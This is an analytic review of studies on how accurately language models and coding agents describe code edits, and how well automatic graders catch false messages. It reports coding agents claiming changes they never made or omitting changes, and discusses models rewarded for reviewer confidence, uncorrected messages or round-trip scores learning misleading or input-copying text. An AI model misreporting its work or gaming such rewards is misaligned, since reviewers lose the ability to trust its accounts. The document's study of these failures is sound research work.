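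Checking an explanation can take a lot of time. For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), people with three to five years' experience labelled 1,756 generated explanations of bug repairs and judged 69% of them incorrect. The labelling took 178 hours, or about six minutes per explanation, even though the labellers could see the bug report and the developer's fix. An ordinary reviewer has no such fix to compare with. If most explanations were this unreliable, checking each one properly might take a reviewer more time than the explanations saved, but trusting them unchecked would often lead the reviewer to believe something false.

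In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed were often concerned that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. They offered helpful strategies for the other severe challenges of reviewing with AI, but not for this one.

The evidence for both the gains and the harms comes from small or indirect experiments, so the net effect is not yet known. The experiments do suggest that a model rewarded when its rationale gets an edit accepted, or makes a reviewer feel confident, could learn to write the incomplete comments that raised confidence without improving accuracy. A safer measure would count the reviewer's correct decisions on a mix of sound and faulty edits.

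### Treating the description as a claim

A description can also sway an automated reviewer, a model that recommends whether to accept a pull request. Like a human reviewer, the model should treat each description as a claim and check it against the code. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to security reviews. It assumes that a pull request's author controls the title, description, comments and tests, so a reviewer must check any claims in them against the implementation and the surrounding code. The rule doesn't require suspicion of every author, since an honest author can also be mistaken.

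The reviewer can split edit B's rationale, "round up so that a partial last page is shown", into two claims, that the code rounds up and that it shows a partial last page. The second claim holds for 25 items, but the first fails for 20, because edit B adds a page even though there is nothing to round. The rationale helps the reviewer find the fault only if they test both claims.

Software can do some of this checking if the explanation is precise enough to run. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns a description of a problem into symbolic conditions and tests, and its experiments include using them to filter out wrong patches. For `page_count`, one condition might be that the pages have room for every item. Edit B would pass because it always meets that condition, but it would fail a second condition, that no page is empty, at 20 items. An executable explanation can be as incomplete as a written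 one, though anyone can run it on thousands of totals in a moment.

The reviewer's explanation needs the same scrutiny. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 12 pull requests with real security flaws. It blocked ten, but it identified the actual flaw and supported the finding with evidence from the code in only four. In the other six, a programmer who fixed only what the review had properly established could have left the real flaw in place. The researchers therefore count a block as justified only if the review names the affected behaviour, the missing safeguard and the consequence, and points to the code that proves it.

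Reading the code isn't enough to check a rationale's claims about what the owner wanted, so the reviewer has to compare those claims with the original request or ask the owner.

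## How often do generated messages misdescribe the edit?

A message can misdescribe an edit in four ways, and each requires different evidence to detect. The examples below describe edit B, which replaces `total // size` with `total // size + 1`.

| Error | Example | How a checker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the diff | "Round the page count up" | By trying 20 items, where there is nothing to round but the code still adds a page |
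| Inventing a change | "Add one to the page count and test it on an empty list" | By looking for the test, which isn't in the diff |
| Omitting a change | "Add one to the page count", if the edit also recolours the page buttons | By reading the rest of the diff |
| Stating a purpose that nothing supports | "Add one to the page count because sellers complained" | By searching the request and the issue reports, which don't mention sellers |

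An unsupported purpose may still be true, since the sellers could have complained by phone. A judge who sees only the diff can't tell, so any error rate depends on what the judges could see and which of the four errors they counted.

### Small models trained to write commit messages

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, manually checked commit messages generated by three models. They had further trained each model on CommitBench, a collection of commits and their human-written messages from more than 72,000 GitHub projects. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are general language models, while CCT5 is much smaller and had already been trained on 1.5 million code changes paired with messages. Because all three learned by imitating human messages, the results are directly relevant to rationales as training targets.

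Each model used the diffs to write messages for the same 268 edits. Two of the researchers then classified the messages, counting one as hallucinated if it clearly departed from the diff or the task, or made no sense on its own.

| | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 220 million | 8 billion | 7 billion |
| Same meaning as the human message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Different from it, but informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
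| Too vague to be useful | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Undecidable without project knowledge | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Hallucinated | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |

About nine in ten of the hallucinated messages conflicted with the diff, either by describing the change incorrectly or by adding something the diff didn't contain. These are the first two errors in the earlier table, and the other two were mostly left out of the count. A message counted as informative if it described part of the change specifically, even if it omitted the rest and gave no reason. A reason that could be true but needed checking went into the undecidable row.

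If every undecidable message were false, the rates of false statements would rise to about 25% for CCT5, 38% for Llama and 30% for Qwen, and CCT5 would have the lowest rate instead of Qwen. The true rates lie somewhere between the original figures and these, and counting omissions as well would raise them.

The same models did much worse when asked to write review comments, 43% to 47% of which were hallucinated. A review comment has to identify a fault in the edit rather than just describe the edit, as a commit message does, and some of the models' comments objected to faults that weren't there.

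### How reliable are the labels?

The two annotators often disagreed at first. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when two people always give the same label and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. On commit messages, kappa was 0.30 in the first trial round and 0.38 in the second, after the researchers refined their guidelines. If the labels were spread roughly as in the table above, 0.38 would mean the annotators agreed on about 55% of the messages. They reached 0.96 after discussing their disagreements, so that figure doesn't measure how often they would have chosen the same label independently. They split the remaining messages between them and checked each other's work.

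One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a message is wrong. An edit to Nomad, a program that runs software across many servers, changed how it recovers from a file called peers.json. The old code read the file the same way for every protocol version. The new code keeps that method for versions below 3 and adds another for version 3 and above. CCT5's message described the edit as fixing recovery "for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues count this as a misreading, saying that the edit adds support for versions below 3. But the diff they print shows that those versions keep the old method, and the human-written message also describes the edit as adding support for version 3. CCT5 therefore named the right version, though "fix" may be the wrong word for new support.

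In another example, the code checked one variable for a setting but then read the setting from a different one. The edit made the check use the second variable. Llama described this as fixing a typo, and the researchers labelled the message hallucinated. The message does make a change in the program's behaviour sound like a spelling correction, though the original mistake may well have been a typing error.

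The two debatable labels make the difference between 14% and 22% less certain, especially since a sample of 268 already leaves a margin of error of four or five points on each rate. They don't overturn the result, though, and other annotators might also have found errors that the original two missed.

The rates also lack a human baseline. The researchers accepted any generated message that meant the same as the human one, so a message that repeated a programmer's mistake would have passed.

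### Can a simple score pick out the wrong messages?

Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic scores as ways to flag messages that may misdescribe the edit. Some compare the generated message with the human-written one or with the code. Others measure a model's confidence in each word of the message, or how strongly each part of the diff influences those words.

ROC-AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scores would give 50%. The best single score for commit messages reached 61.7%, and a combination of several reached 75.3%. A combination that didn't need a human message for comparison did almost as well, which matters because a new edit doesn't have one.

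The paper's best single score for detecting false messages was the similarity between the message and the code. False messages resembled the code slightly more than accurate ones did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A message can repeat the names in a diff and still describe the change incorrectly. Low overlap with the human message would have been a slightly better warning sign. The paper reports a ROC-AUC of 35.4% when high overlap is treated as the warning, which is equivalent to 64.6% for low overlap.

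High confidence was associated with sound messages for Qwen but with hallucinated ones for Llama. Messages that depended more on the changed lines were less likely to be false.

Even the combined score would work poorly as an automatic classifier. It classified 77.8% of the messages correctly, or 78.9% without the human message. Only about 21% of the messages in this test were hallucinated, so labelling every message as not hallucinated would have been right about 79% of the time. The score's ROC-AUC of 75% does mean that it ranks messages usefully, so a reviewer with time to check only some of them could start with the most suspicious. The researchers fitted the combination to their own labelled messages and describe no separate test set, so it may do worse on new ones. Language models that read both the message and the diff are another option, and Zhang and colleagues built CodeFuse-CommitEval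 to test them.

### Do larger models make fewer mistakes?

These were small models, and Liu and colleagues left out commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 because of the cost. The small models' rates can't be applied to a 2026 frontier model, which is far larger and may read a whole project before it writes a message.

There is some older evidence that better models remove part of the problem. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V2-Chat a diff with 16 examples of similar edits and their messages. The researchers then examined 200 generated messages that scored zero on all four measures of overlap with the human-written message.

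In 117 of the 200 cases (58.5%), the generated message was correct but scored low because it used different words from the human message or was more informative. Counting low scores as errors would have misclassified all of these messages. For one edit, the human had written only "Update urls.js", while GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly described a fix to a web address on the Czech version of a site.

The other 83 messages were wrong. Of these, 29 were caused by the model's own errors, and GPT-4 wrote a correct message for 23 of them. Misleading examples caused another 33, and removing the examples fixed them all. The last 21 needed information from outside the diff, such as an issue report, and the researchers didn't try to fix those without it.

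After both remedies, 27 of the 83 wrong messages remain wrong, and 21 of those lack information that isn't in the diff, as the information argument predicts. These counts don't give GPT-4's error rate, because the researchers chose messages that had scored zero and tried GPT-4 only on cases that another model had already failed. GPT-4 could have made mistakes on edits that the weaker models described correctly.

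Wu and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rate messages for 100 commits on a scale of 1 to 5. Messages from both models averaged about 4 for informativeness, compared with about 3.6 for human messages. Generated messages can therefore seem better to readers than human ones, even if some are false.

### Pull requests written by coding agents

Unlike the models in these experiments, a coding agent usually starts from a request and makes the edit itself, so it can have information that the diff omits. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) dates the collection's pull requests from December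 2024 to August 2025, so they also predate the models of 2026.

Nobody could read so many pull requests closely, so the researchers gave each one a score for how well its title and description fit the change:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The task part checks whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. The researchers flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61.

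If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that claims new tests when the agent changed no test file can score at most 0.6, which is low enough to be flagged. A description that fails completely on only scope or only task type can still score 0.7, which passes. "Round up so that a partial last page is shown" would also pass for edit B, because it is short, like the change, mentions no missing file and sounds like a bug fix, and the formula doesn't check what the new line does.

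The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check how reliable the score was. Precision was 0.742 and recall was 0.548, so about a quarter of the flagged pull requests in this sample were false alarms, and the score missed almost half of the misaligned ones.

These figures allow a rough correction. If 74.2% of the 406 flagged pull requests are real cases, and those make up 54.8% of all real cases, the total is about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. That is probably too low. The figures are consistent with a sample in which 31 of 600 pull requests were flagged, a larger share than in the full collection, which makes the score appear to miss fewer cases than it does. If the unflagged pull requests in the sample were typical of all unflagged ones, the total would be nearer 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the researchers spread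 the sample across high and low scores, so it probably contains too many doubtful cases.

Other automatic measures give very different results. Gong and colleagues also tried a measure that compares the meaning of the description with that of the code. It flagged 60% of the pull requests, with a precision of only 0.083. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares descriptions with diffs partly by the words they share, a method that could miss a false description if it repeats names from the code.

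The researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions they had judged partly or wholly misaligned with the code changes, sorting them by type of error. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text. Five rarer types of error made up the rest.

The 45.4% is a share of the classified cases, so it doesn't mean that agents invent changes in almost half of their pull requests. Most pull requests entered the pool because the score flagged them, and the score detects missing test files much better than misread lines of code. A closer reading of unflagged pull requests might have found a different mix of cases.

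The types of misdescription also varied by agent. Copilot claimed changes it never made in 74.0% of its classified cases, while Cursor's most common fault was leaving changes out (52.8%).

### Why 1.7% and 20% don't conflict

It would be easy to conclude that agents in real projects misdescribe their edits about a tenth as often as the small models did. But the two studies counted different things:

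| | Liu and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Commit message | Title and description of a pull request |
| Writer | Small model trained to imitate messages | Commercial coding agent |
| How they found errors | People read every message | A formula scored every description |
| What counted | A clear conflict with the diff or the task | A low overall score |
| Partly wrong text | Usually counted, if one statement was false | Counted as aligned in the 1.7% |
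| Result | 14.2% to 21.6% | 1.7% |

One false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate description would probably count as a misdescription in the first study but not in the second. The second study's formula can also flag an agent that opens a pull request announcing what it is about to do and then commits no code. The small models in the first study could hardly make this mistake, because the researchers always gave them a finished diff to describe.

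The agents may really be more accurate, since they are more capable models and know more about the edit. Showing this would require people to check a random sample of the agents' descriptions sentence by sentence and apply the same rules to human descriptions.

### Do projects reject misdescribed edits?

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust. But Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those.

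| | Flagged | Accepted | Not flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 406 | 28.3% | 22,841 | 80.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 2,441 | 59.4% |
| The other four agents | 172 | 62.2% | 20,400 | 82.5% |

The last row follows from the paper's counts. Without Copilot, the gap in acceptance rates between flagged and other pull requests shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. Most of the remaining gap comes from Codex, whose pull requests were accepted 62.5% of the time when flagged and 87.2% otherwise. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could be due to chance, and Claude Code had only two flagged pull requests.

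Copilot's figure may reflect unfinished or abandoned work. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If many of Copilot's flagged pull requests were in this state, projects rejected them because there was little or nothing to accept. The missing work would then explain both the false description and the rejection, and a more accurate description wouldn't have gotten the edit accepted.

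The association between flagging and rejection remained after the researchers controlled for the amount of changed code, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. An ordinary control for the agent adjusts for Copilot's lower overall acceptance rate, but it doesn't account for flagging being linked to a much larger drop in acceptance for Copilot (56 points) than for Cursor (6 points). The study is observational, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

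The result for waiting times is more fragile. Flagged pull requests that projects accepted took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The researchers estimate from this that about 40 hours were wasted on each. But the breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were accepted, and those took about 34 hours on average. If both figures are right, the three missing ones took more than a month on average and raised the overall average by over 20 hours. For Copilot, flagged pull requests were accepted faster than the others, though there were only eight.

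A lower acceptance rate for pull requests with false descriptions does not show that the descriptions did harm, because reviewers may be right to reject those pull requests.

### Generating the reason for an edit

Most of the errors counted so far are in descriptions of what changed. In *Towards Generating the Rationale for Code Changes*, Casillo, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate only the reason for a change. They presented the work at a conference session for replications and negative results.

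Casillo and colleagues trained CodeT5+, a model for code, to write the reason for a commit from its diff. To collect examples, they built a classifier to find commit messages that state a reason, then used a language model to extract the sentences that contain it. They kept only small edits, with at most ten changed lines in one place in one file, which gave them 45,945 commits paired with their reasons. The model succeeded in only a minority of cases. Results were encouraging under some conditions but poor when the model had low confidence in its output, and the researchers call the outcome partially negative.

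There are at least two possible explanations. Only about 75% of the extracted pairs were meaningful, so up to a quarter of the examples may have taught the model something wrong. The model also had only the diff, which may not have contained the information it needed. A larger model and cleaner examples would help with the first problem and with reasons that are easy to guess, such as correcting a spelling mistake.

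To give the other reasons, the model needs the request or the discussion around the edit. Extracting the reason from these is also error-prone. Sun and colleagues built a tool for this called Argus, and only about half of the sentences it labelled as rationale were labelled correctly.

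## How well can a grader tell when a message and an edit disagree?

A person may need several minutes to check one explanation, while training a model usually takes thousands of scored examples. The grader of a rationale will therefore usually be a program. Researchers have tried four main kinds, and each can give a bad message a good score:

| Method | What the grader does | A bad message it can reward |
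|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Counts the words a message shares with a human-written one | One that copies the human's wording but reverses the meaning |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model to rate the message | One that gives a fluent but invented reason |
| Consistency check | Asks a language model whether the message and the diff agree | One whose false purpose fits the diff |
| Rebuilding the edit | Asks a model to redo the edit from the message | One that recites the new code |

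### Comparing the message with a human one

BLEU works out what share of a message's single words, pairs, runs of three and runs of four also occur in a human-written reference. It then combines the four shares. Suppose the reference for edit A of `page_count` is "round up so that a partial last page is shown", and a model writes "round down so that a partial last page is shown". Nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine pairs, six of the eight runs of three and five of the seven runs of four:

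(9/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.78

The highest possible score is 1, so the false message does very well, while the true message "Use ceiling division in page_count" scores 0.

Zeng and colleagues measured how well such scores match people's judgement. Six experienced developers rated the what and the why of 400 generated messages from 0 to 4. The researchers compared the average ratings with several automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

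| Grader | Correlation with people on the what | Correlation with people on the why |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared sequence of words | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| SBERT, which compares the meaning of whole sentences | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Poor references explain only part of the failure. When the researchers kept only the 236 commits whose human message described the change well, METEOR's correlation on describing what changed rose to 0.53, but BLEU's hardly moved. The most common problem was that the human and generated messages described different aspects of the same edit. In one case, the human wrote that hashes could now create new threads, while the generated message named the new parameter and the changed function call.

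Besides ratings, the corrections people make to a generated message are evidence of what they think of it. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation* (2024), Tsvetkov, Eliseeva and colleagues at JetBrains tested whether text metrics predict how much correcting a message needs. Eleven researchers and doctoral students edited messages that GPT-4 had written for 15 commits until they thought them good enough to publish. This gave 57 corrected messages, which the team extended to 656 pairs by having a model imitate the corrections.

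The amount of correction a message needed barely correlated with its METEOR score (0.04) and correlated only weakly with its BLEU score (−0.17, meaning that higher-scoring messages tended to need fewer changes). Edit distance, the number of characters someone must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.74.

That result probably reflects the length of the messages more than their accuracy. In the hand-edited pairs, the generated messages averaged 636 characters and the corrected ones 282, so people were mostly cutting. A long message has a large edit distance from any short reference and also needs a lot of cutting, whether or not it is accurate. The team also used edit distance to measure how much people corrected, which favours edit distance as a predictor.

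A lack of corrections also doesn't show that a message is right. In a month of logs from PyCharm, JetBrains' Python editor, users committed 78% of the generated messages unchanged. Tsvetkov and colleagues suggest that these messages may have been good enough, or that users may not have thought them worth checking. A model rewarded for avoiding corrections could do well by writing short messages that nobody reads closely. The study didn't test a model as a judge, so it can't show whether GPT-4's ratings would have predicted the corrections any better.

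### Asking a model for a rating

In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did much better than the text metrics. The prompt defined the "what" and the "why", gave a scale for each, and then presented the diff and the message. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its correlation with human ratings of the "why" from 0.64 to 0.78 for human-written messages. It later also reached 0.78 on generated messages.

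The researchers call this near human level because pairs of volunteers correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. But they compared GPT-4 with the average of six people, which is easier to correlate with than any one person's ratings because individual quirks partly cancel out. Pairs of volunteers correlated at about 0.67 on the what. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a seventh volunteer like them would correlate with the group's average at about 0.79, well above GPT-4's 0.65. On the why, that figure is about 0.8, and GPT-4 was close to it.

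The sample also made good and bad messages easier to tell apart. Most generated messages had scored well in a trial round, so the researchers told the models to write poor ones for a fifth of the commits. A grader used in training would often have to choose between two decent messages, which is harder.

A high correlation on the why also doesn't mean that GPT-4 can spot a false reason. The volunteers rated how well each message explained the rationale, and a clear, specific, invented reason can explain it very well. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CommitSuite*, use a judge with the same gap. Their grader, the language model DeepSeek-V3, answers five yes/no questions about each message:

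| Criterion | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Rationality | Whether the message contains a why |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it says what changed and covers every affected file |
| Non-redundancy | Whether it avoids repetition and useless detail |
| Authenticity | Whether it avoids claiming changes that aren't in the code |
| Logicality | Whether its content is reasonable and logical |

The message "Add one to the page count because sellers complained" would pass on rationality even if no seller had complained. It would also pass on authenticity, because the complaint is not a code change. Logicality is the only other criterion a grader could use to reject it, and the message would pass on that too, because it is logical for sellers to complain about missing items.

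Three developers labelled 300 messages by the same criteria and settled their disagreements. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with their final labels at a kappa of 0.849, slightly above the 0.817 that the developers had averaged with one another. This agreement is strong, but it covers all five questions together. For authenticity alone, the paper reports a precision of 95.9%, a recall of 92.4% and an accuracy of 90.3%. These figures imply that about 48 of the 300 messages claimed a change that wasn't there, and that DeepSeek-V3 missed about ten of them, or roughly a fifth.

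An error of that size matters when the scores are close. Wan and colleagues had six language models write messages for 1,000 commits, and the judge found between 98.5% and 100% of each model's messages authentic. A judge that misses a fifth of the invented changes can't rank models whose scores all fall within 1.5 points. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the six models, and it found 99.7% of its own messages authentic.

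The same judge passed only 49.6% of human messages on authenticity. It is hard to believe that half of all programmers' messages describe changes they hadn't made, and the judge may have failed some messages for being vague. The human messages also came from a random sample of the whole collection, whereas the models described commits chosen because their original messages covered both what changed and why.

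Both papers appeared in 2026, but their judges were a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which dates from the end of 2024. Newer models may well miss fewer invented changes.

### Planting errors in true messages

Zhang and colleagues used a more direct test in CodeFuse-CommitEval, in which a model is given a message and a diff and judges only whether they agree.

The researchers started with 50,000 commits from projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many large open-source programs. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to alter the messages in seven ways. After filtering, the benchmark had 52,127 pairs of messages and diffs, 32,160 with the original message and 19,967 with an altered one. They checked 100 altered messages of each kind by hand and found that 694 of the 700 disagreed with the diff.

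The invented examples below alter a true message for edit B, "Add one to the result of page_count so that the last page has room for a new item". The last two columns show how often six language models caught each kind of error under the simplest instructions.

| What the alteration gets wrong | Example | Pairs | Caught on average | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | "the result of item_count" | 381 | 61% | 18% and 83% |
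| File path | Names a file that the edit didn't touch | 189 | 73% | 32% and 91% |
| Component | "in the search box" | 5,242 | 69% | 23% and 92% |
| Operation | "Subtract one" | 6,856 | 66% | 26% and 82% |
| Purpose | "so that pages load faster" | 2,983 | 47% | 16% and 67% |
| Missing change | Leaves out one of two changes | 176 | 64% | 26% and 85% |
| Added change | "and test it on an empty list" | 4,140 | 66% | 17% and 96% |

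All six models are open-weight and range from Llama-3.1-8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2. Each model judged every pair five times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

### The headline result is the wrong way round

According to the paper's abstract, the models detect inconsistent messages more reliably than consistent ones, with an average recall of 85.95% and an average specificity of 63.8%. The paper defines recall as the share of inconsistent messages that a model catches, and specificity as the share of consistent messages that it recognizes as consistent. But the paper's other figures fit only if the labels on the recall and specificity columns are swapped.

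The paper gives gpt-oss-20B's detection rate for each of seven kinds of error. Multiplying each rate by the number of pairs of that kind and adding the results gives about 15,958 caught messages out of 19,967, or 79.92%. This should be the model's recall, but the paper reports it as specificity. The same calculation for Llama gives 22.08%, which the paper also reports as specificity.

Accuracy, the share of all 52,127 pairs that a model judged correctly, gives another check. For gpt-oss-20B, the paper prints a recall of 89.14%, a specificity of 79.92% and an accuracy of 85.61%. With the labels as printed, the accuracy should be:

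(19,967 × 0.8914 + 32,160 × 0.7992) / 52,127 = 83.5%

With the labels swapped, it comes out right:

(32,160 × 0.8914 + 19,967 × 0.7992) / 52,127 = 85.6%

For Llama, the printed labels imply an accuracy of 47.4%. Swapping them gives 62.8%, which matches the 62.82% reported in the paper. A likely cause is that the models answered "Is consistent" with true or false. A program that treated "true" as a detection would have counted each correctly recognized consistent message as a caught inconsistent one.

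This is a recomputation from the tables in the 2025 paper, and the models' raw answers would settle the matter. With the labels swapped, the results under the plain instructions are:

| Model | Inconsistent messages caught | Consistent messages recognized | False purposes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 85.1% | 82.7% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 89.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
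| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.9% | 81.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 59.8% | 84.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 88.1% | 16.4% |
| Average | 63.8% | 86.0% | 47.0% |

The models therefore missed more than a third of the planted errors. The swap doesn't change any model's accuracy, so gpt-oss-20B is still the most accurate overall, but it means Llama approved almost everything, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as raising too many false alarms. A grader that called every message consistent would be right 61.7% of the time on this benchmark, only slightly less often than Llama.

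The swap also changes which instructions look best. The paper recommends first showing the model one consistent and one inconsistent example, because this raised the accuracy of all six models. But with the examples, five of the six caught fewer inconsistent messages. Kimi, for example, caught 77.7% of them, down from 85.1%. The accuracy of these five rose only because they approved more of the consistent messages, which make up most of the benchmark. If one of them gave the rewards in training, adding the examples would let more false messages through.

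Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Kimi caught 92.5% of the inconsistent messages, the highest rate in the study, but also rejected 22% of the consistent ones. Llama's catch rate rose from 22% to 70%, but it rejected almost half of the consistent messages. Qwen, gpt-oss-20B and Mistral caught fewer inconsistent messages with step-by-step reasoning than without it.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a project where inconsistent messages are rarer than the benchmark's 38%. If only 50 of 1,000 messages were inconsistent, gpt-oss-20B would catch 40 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 103 of the 950 consistent messages, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

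A correct verdict can also have a bad reason behind it, and the benchmark scores only the verdict. One message in the benchmark said that an edit added a parent to `renderObject`, when the diff added it to `domObject`. Under the plain instructions, Kimi flagged the wrong name. It also flagged the edit because it seemed to restore a missing line, a misreading caused by having too little of the surrounding code. When given the two examples, Kimi identified the same mismatch but treated it as loose terminology.

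### Why false purposes are the hardest to catch

Under the plain instructions, a false purpose was the hardest error to catch for five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen, did slightly worse on function names. A model can catch the other kinds of error by comparing the message directly with the diff, for example when the message describes subtraction but the diff adds. To judge a purpose, the model has to work out what the new code does and then whether that would serve the stated aim.

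A grader can sometimes catch a false rationale by checking it against what the code does. If the rationale for edit B is "show a partial last page without adding empty ones", a grader can try 20 items and find an empty third page. But other false purposes don't conflict with the code at all. Zhang and colleagues discuss an example from an edit to Apache Doris, a database program.

The edit changed bytes_appended, a function that reports how much data the program has added to a file. The old version contained a debug injection point, a switch that makes a function malfunction on purpose, in this case by returning 0. The edit removed the switch, so the function now always returns the real number. The altered message described the edit as a way to "enhance bytes_appended accuracy for improved monitoring by removing debug injection point".

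The message makes three claims. The edit did remove the injection point, and it arguably improved accuracy, because the number can no longer be a deliberate 0. The claim that the change was "for improved monitoring" is false. According to the researchers, the original commit shows that the programmer was fixing a bug that the injection point could cause.

gpt-oss-20B called the message consistent under all four sets of instructions. When told to reason step by step, it argued that the switch could distort the number and that removing it therefore improved accuracy. This is sensible, but it only supports the part of the message that was already true. The model never asked whether anyone used the number for monitoring.

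Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to reason about purpose. But they learned the real reason by looking up the original commit, which the model couldn't do. The diff neither supports nor rules out monitoring as the reason. A careful reviewer with the same diff would have said they couldn't tell, but the instructions didn't allow that answer. When Liu and colleagues labelled messages by hand, they had a separate category for cases like this.

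The 47% average probably includes both false purposes that the models should have caught and some that no one could have caught by reading the diff. The paper doesn't separate them. Kimi caught 82% of the false purposes when it reasoned step by step, which suggests that many of them did conflict with the code. However, it was also more likely to reject any message, which may account for some of those catches.

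### What the filter may have removed

The benchmark may also contain too few of the purposes that are hardest to check. Some of the original messages were bound to be wrong, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write a message from each diff. They kept an original only if Claude judged that the two messages meant the same thing. This removed 17,840 of the 50,000 originals, or 36%.

Many of the messages the filter threw out may have been bad. But a model that reads only the diff can't report a reason the programmer knew from elsewhere. Suppose the OkHttp commit message had been "Drop ALPN support because apps crash on Android 4.4". Claude, seeing only the deleted code, would probably have written something like "Remove ALPN support". If it then decided that the two messages differed, the filter would have thrown out the programmer's message, which was the better one.

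The altered messages went through the same filter, because each stayed in the benchmark only if Claude's message matched the original and differed from the altered version. Both halves of the benchmark therefore favour commits that a model can describe correctly from the diff alone. Models may do worse on ordinary commits, especially those whose messages explain the purpose of the edit in most detail.

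It isn't clear how strong this effect is. Claude may have accepted many originals as equivalent even when they gave a reason its own message lacked, and the paper doesn't describe what the removed messages said. Reading a few hundred of them would show how many gave a true reason from outside the diff.

### Rebuilding the edit from the message

A grader can also test whether a message contains enough information to repeat the edit. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, have a model describe an edit and then give the description and the old code to a second model, or to the same model with different instructions. The second model tries to write the new code. If x is the real edit, y a description of it and x̂ the rebuilt edit, the score is:

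RTC(x) = E_y [ E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

Here sim is 1 if the rebuilt code matches the real code exactly and 0 otherwise, and each E is an average over several attempts. Some edits are so obvious that the second model could guess them without help, so the researchers repeat the test with only the word "Edit." as the description and subtract that score. They call the difference the lift.

In a test on 1,000 edits from code reviews, Google's Gemini Pro rebuilt 12.9% of the edits exactly from its own descriptions, 12.4 points more than without them. The smaller Gemini Nano 2 rebuilt 5.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. Without the descriptions, the models could guess almost none of the edits.

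This method can catch the mistake in the `page_count` example. If the rationale for edit B is "round up so that a partial last page is shown", a competent second model will probably write edit A instead. That code won't match edit B, so the message gets a low score without anyone having to think of testing 20 items.

But a score can also be low when the message and the edit agree. A second model that reads the same sentence might write math.ceil(total / size), which rounds up correctly but doesn't match edit A character for character. The second model may also be bad at editing. Even given the reviewers' own comments, Gemini Pro produced the programmer's exact edit only 19.4% of the time, though some of those comments had little to do with the edit. Allamanis and colleagues prefer to run tests where a project has them. The math.ceil version would pass them, but if the only test is the one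 on 25 items, edit B would pass too.

A high score can be just as misleading. The message "Replace the line with return total // size + 1" is enough to rebuild edit B perfectly, but it gives a reviewer no information beyond the diff. The researchers warn that a model trained to maximize the score could learn to repeat its input in this way. They also found that, across seven models, scores on whole functions had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on an established test of code writing. This supports the method as a measure of coding skill, but it doesn't show that people would prefer high-scoring descriptions.

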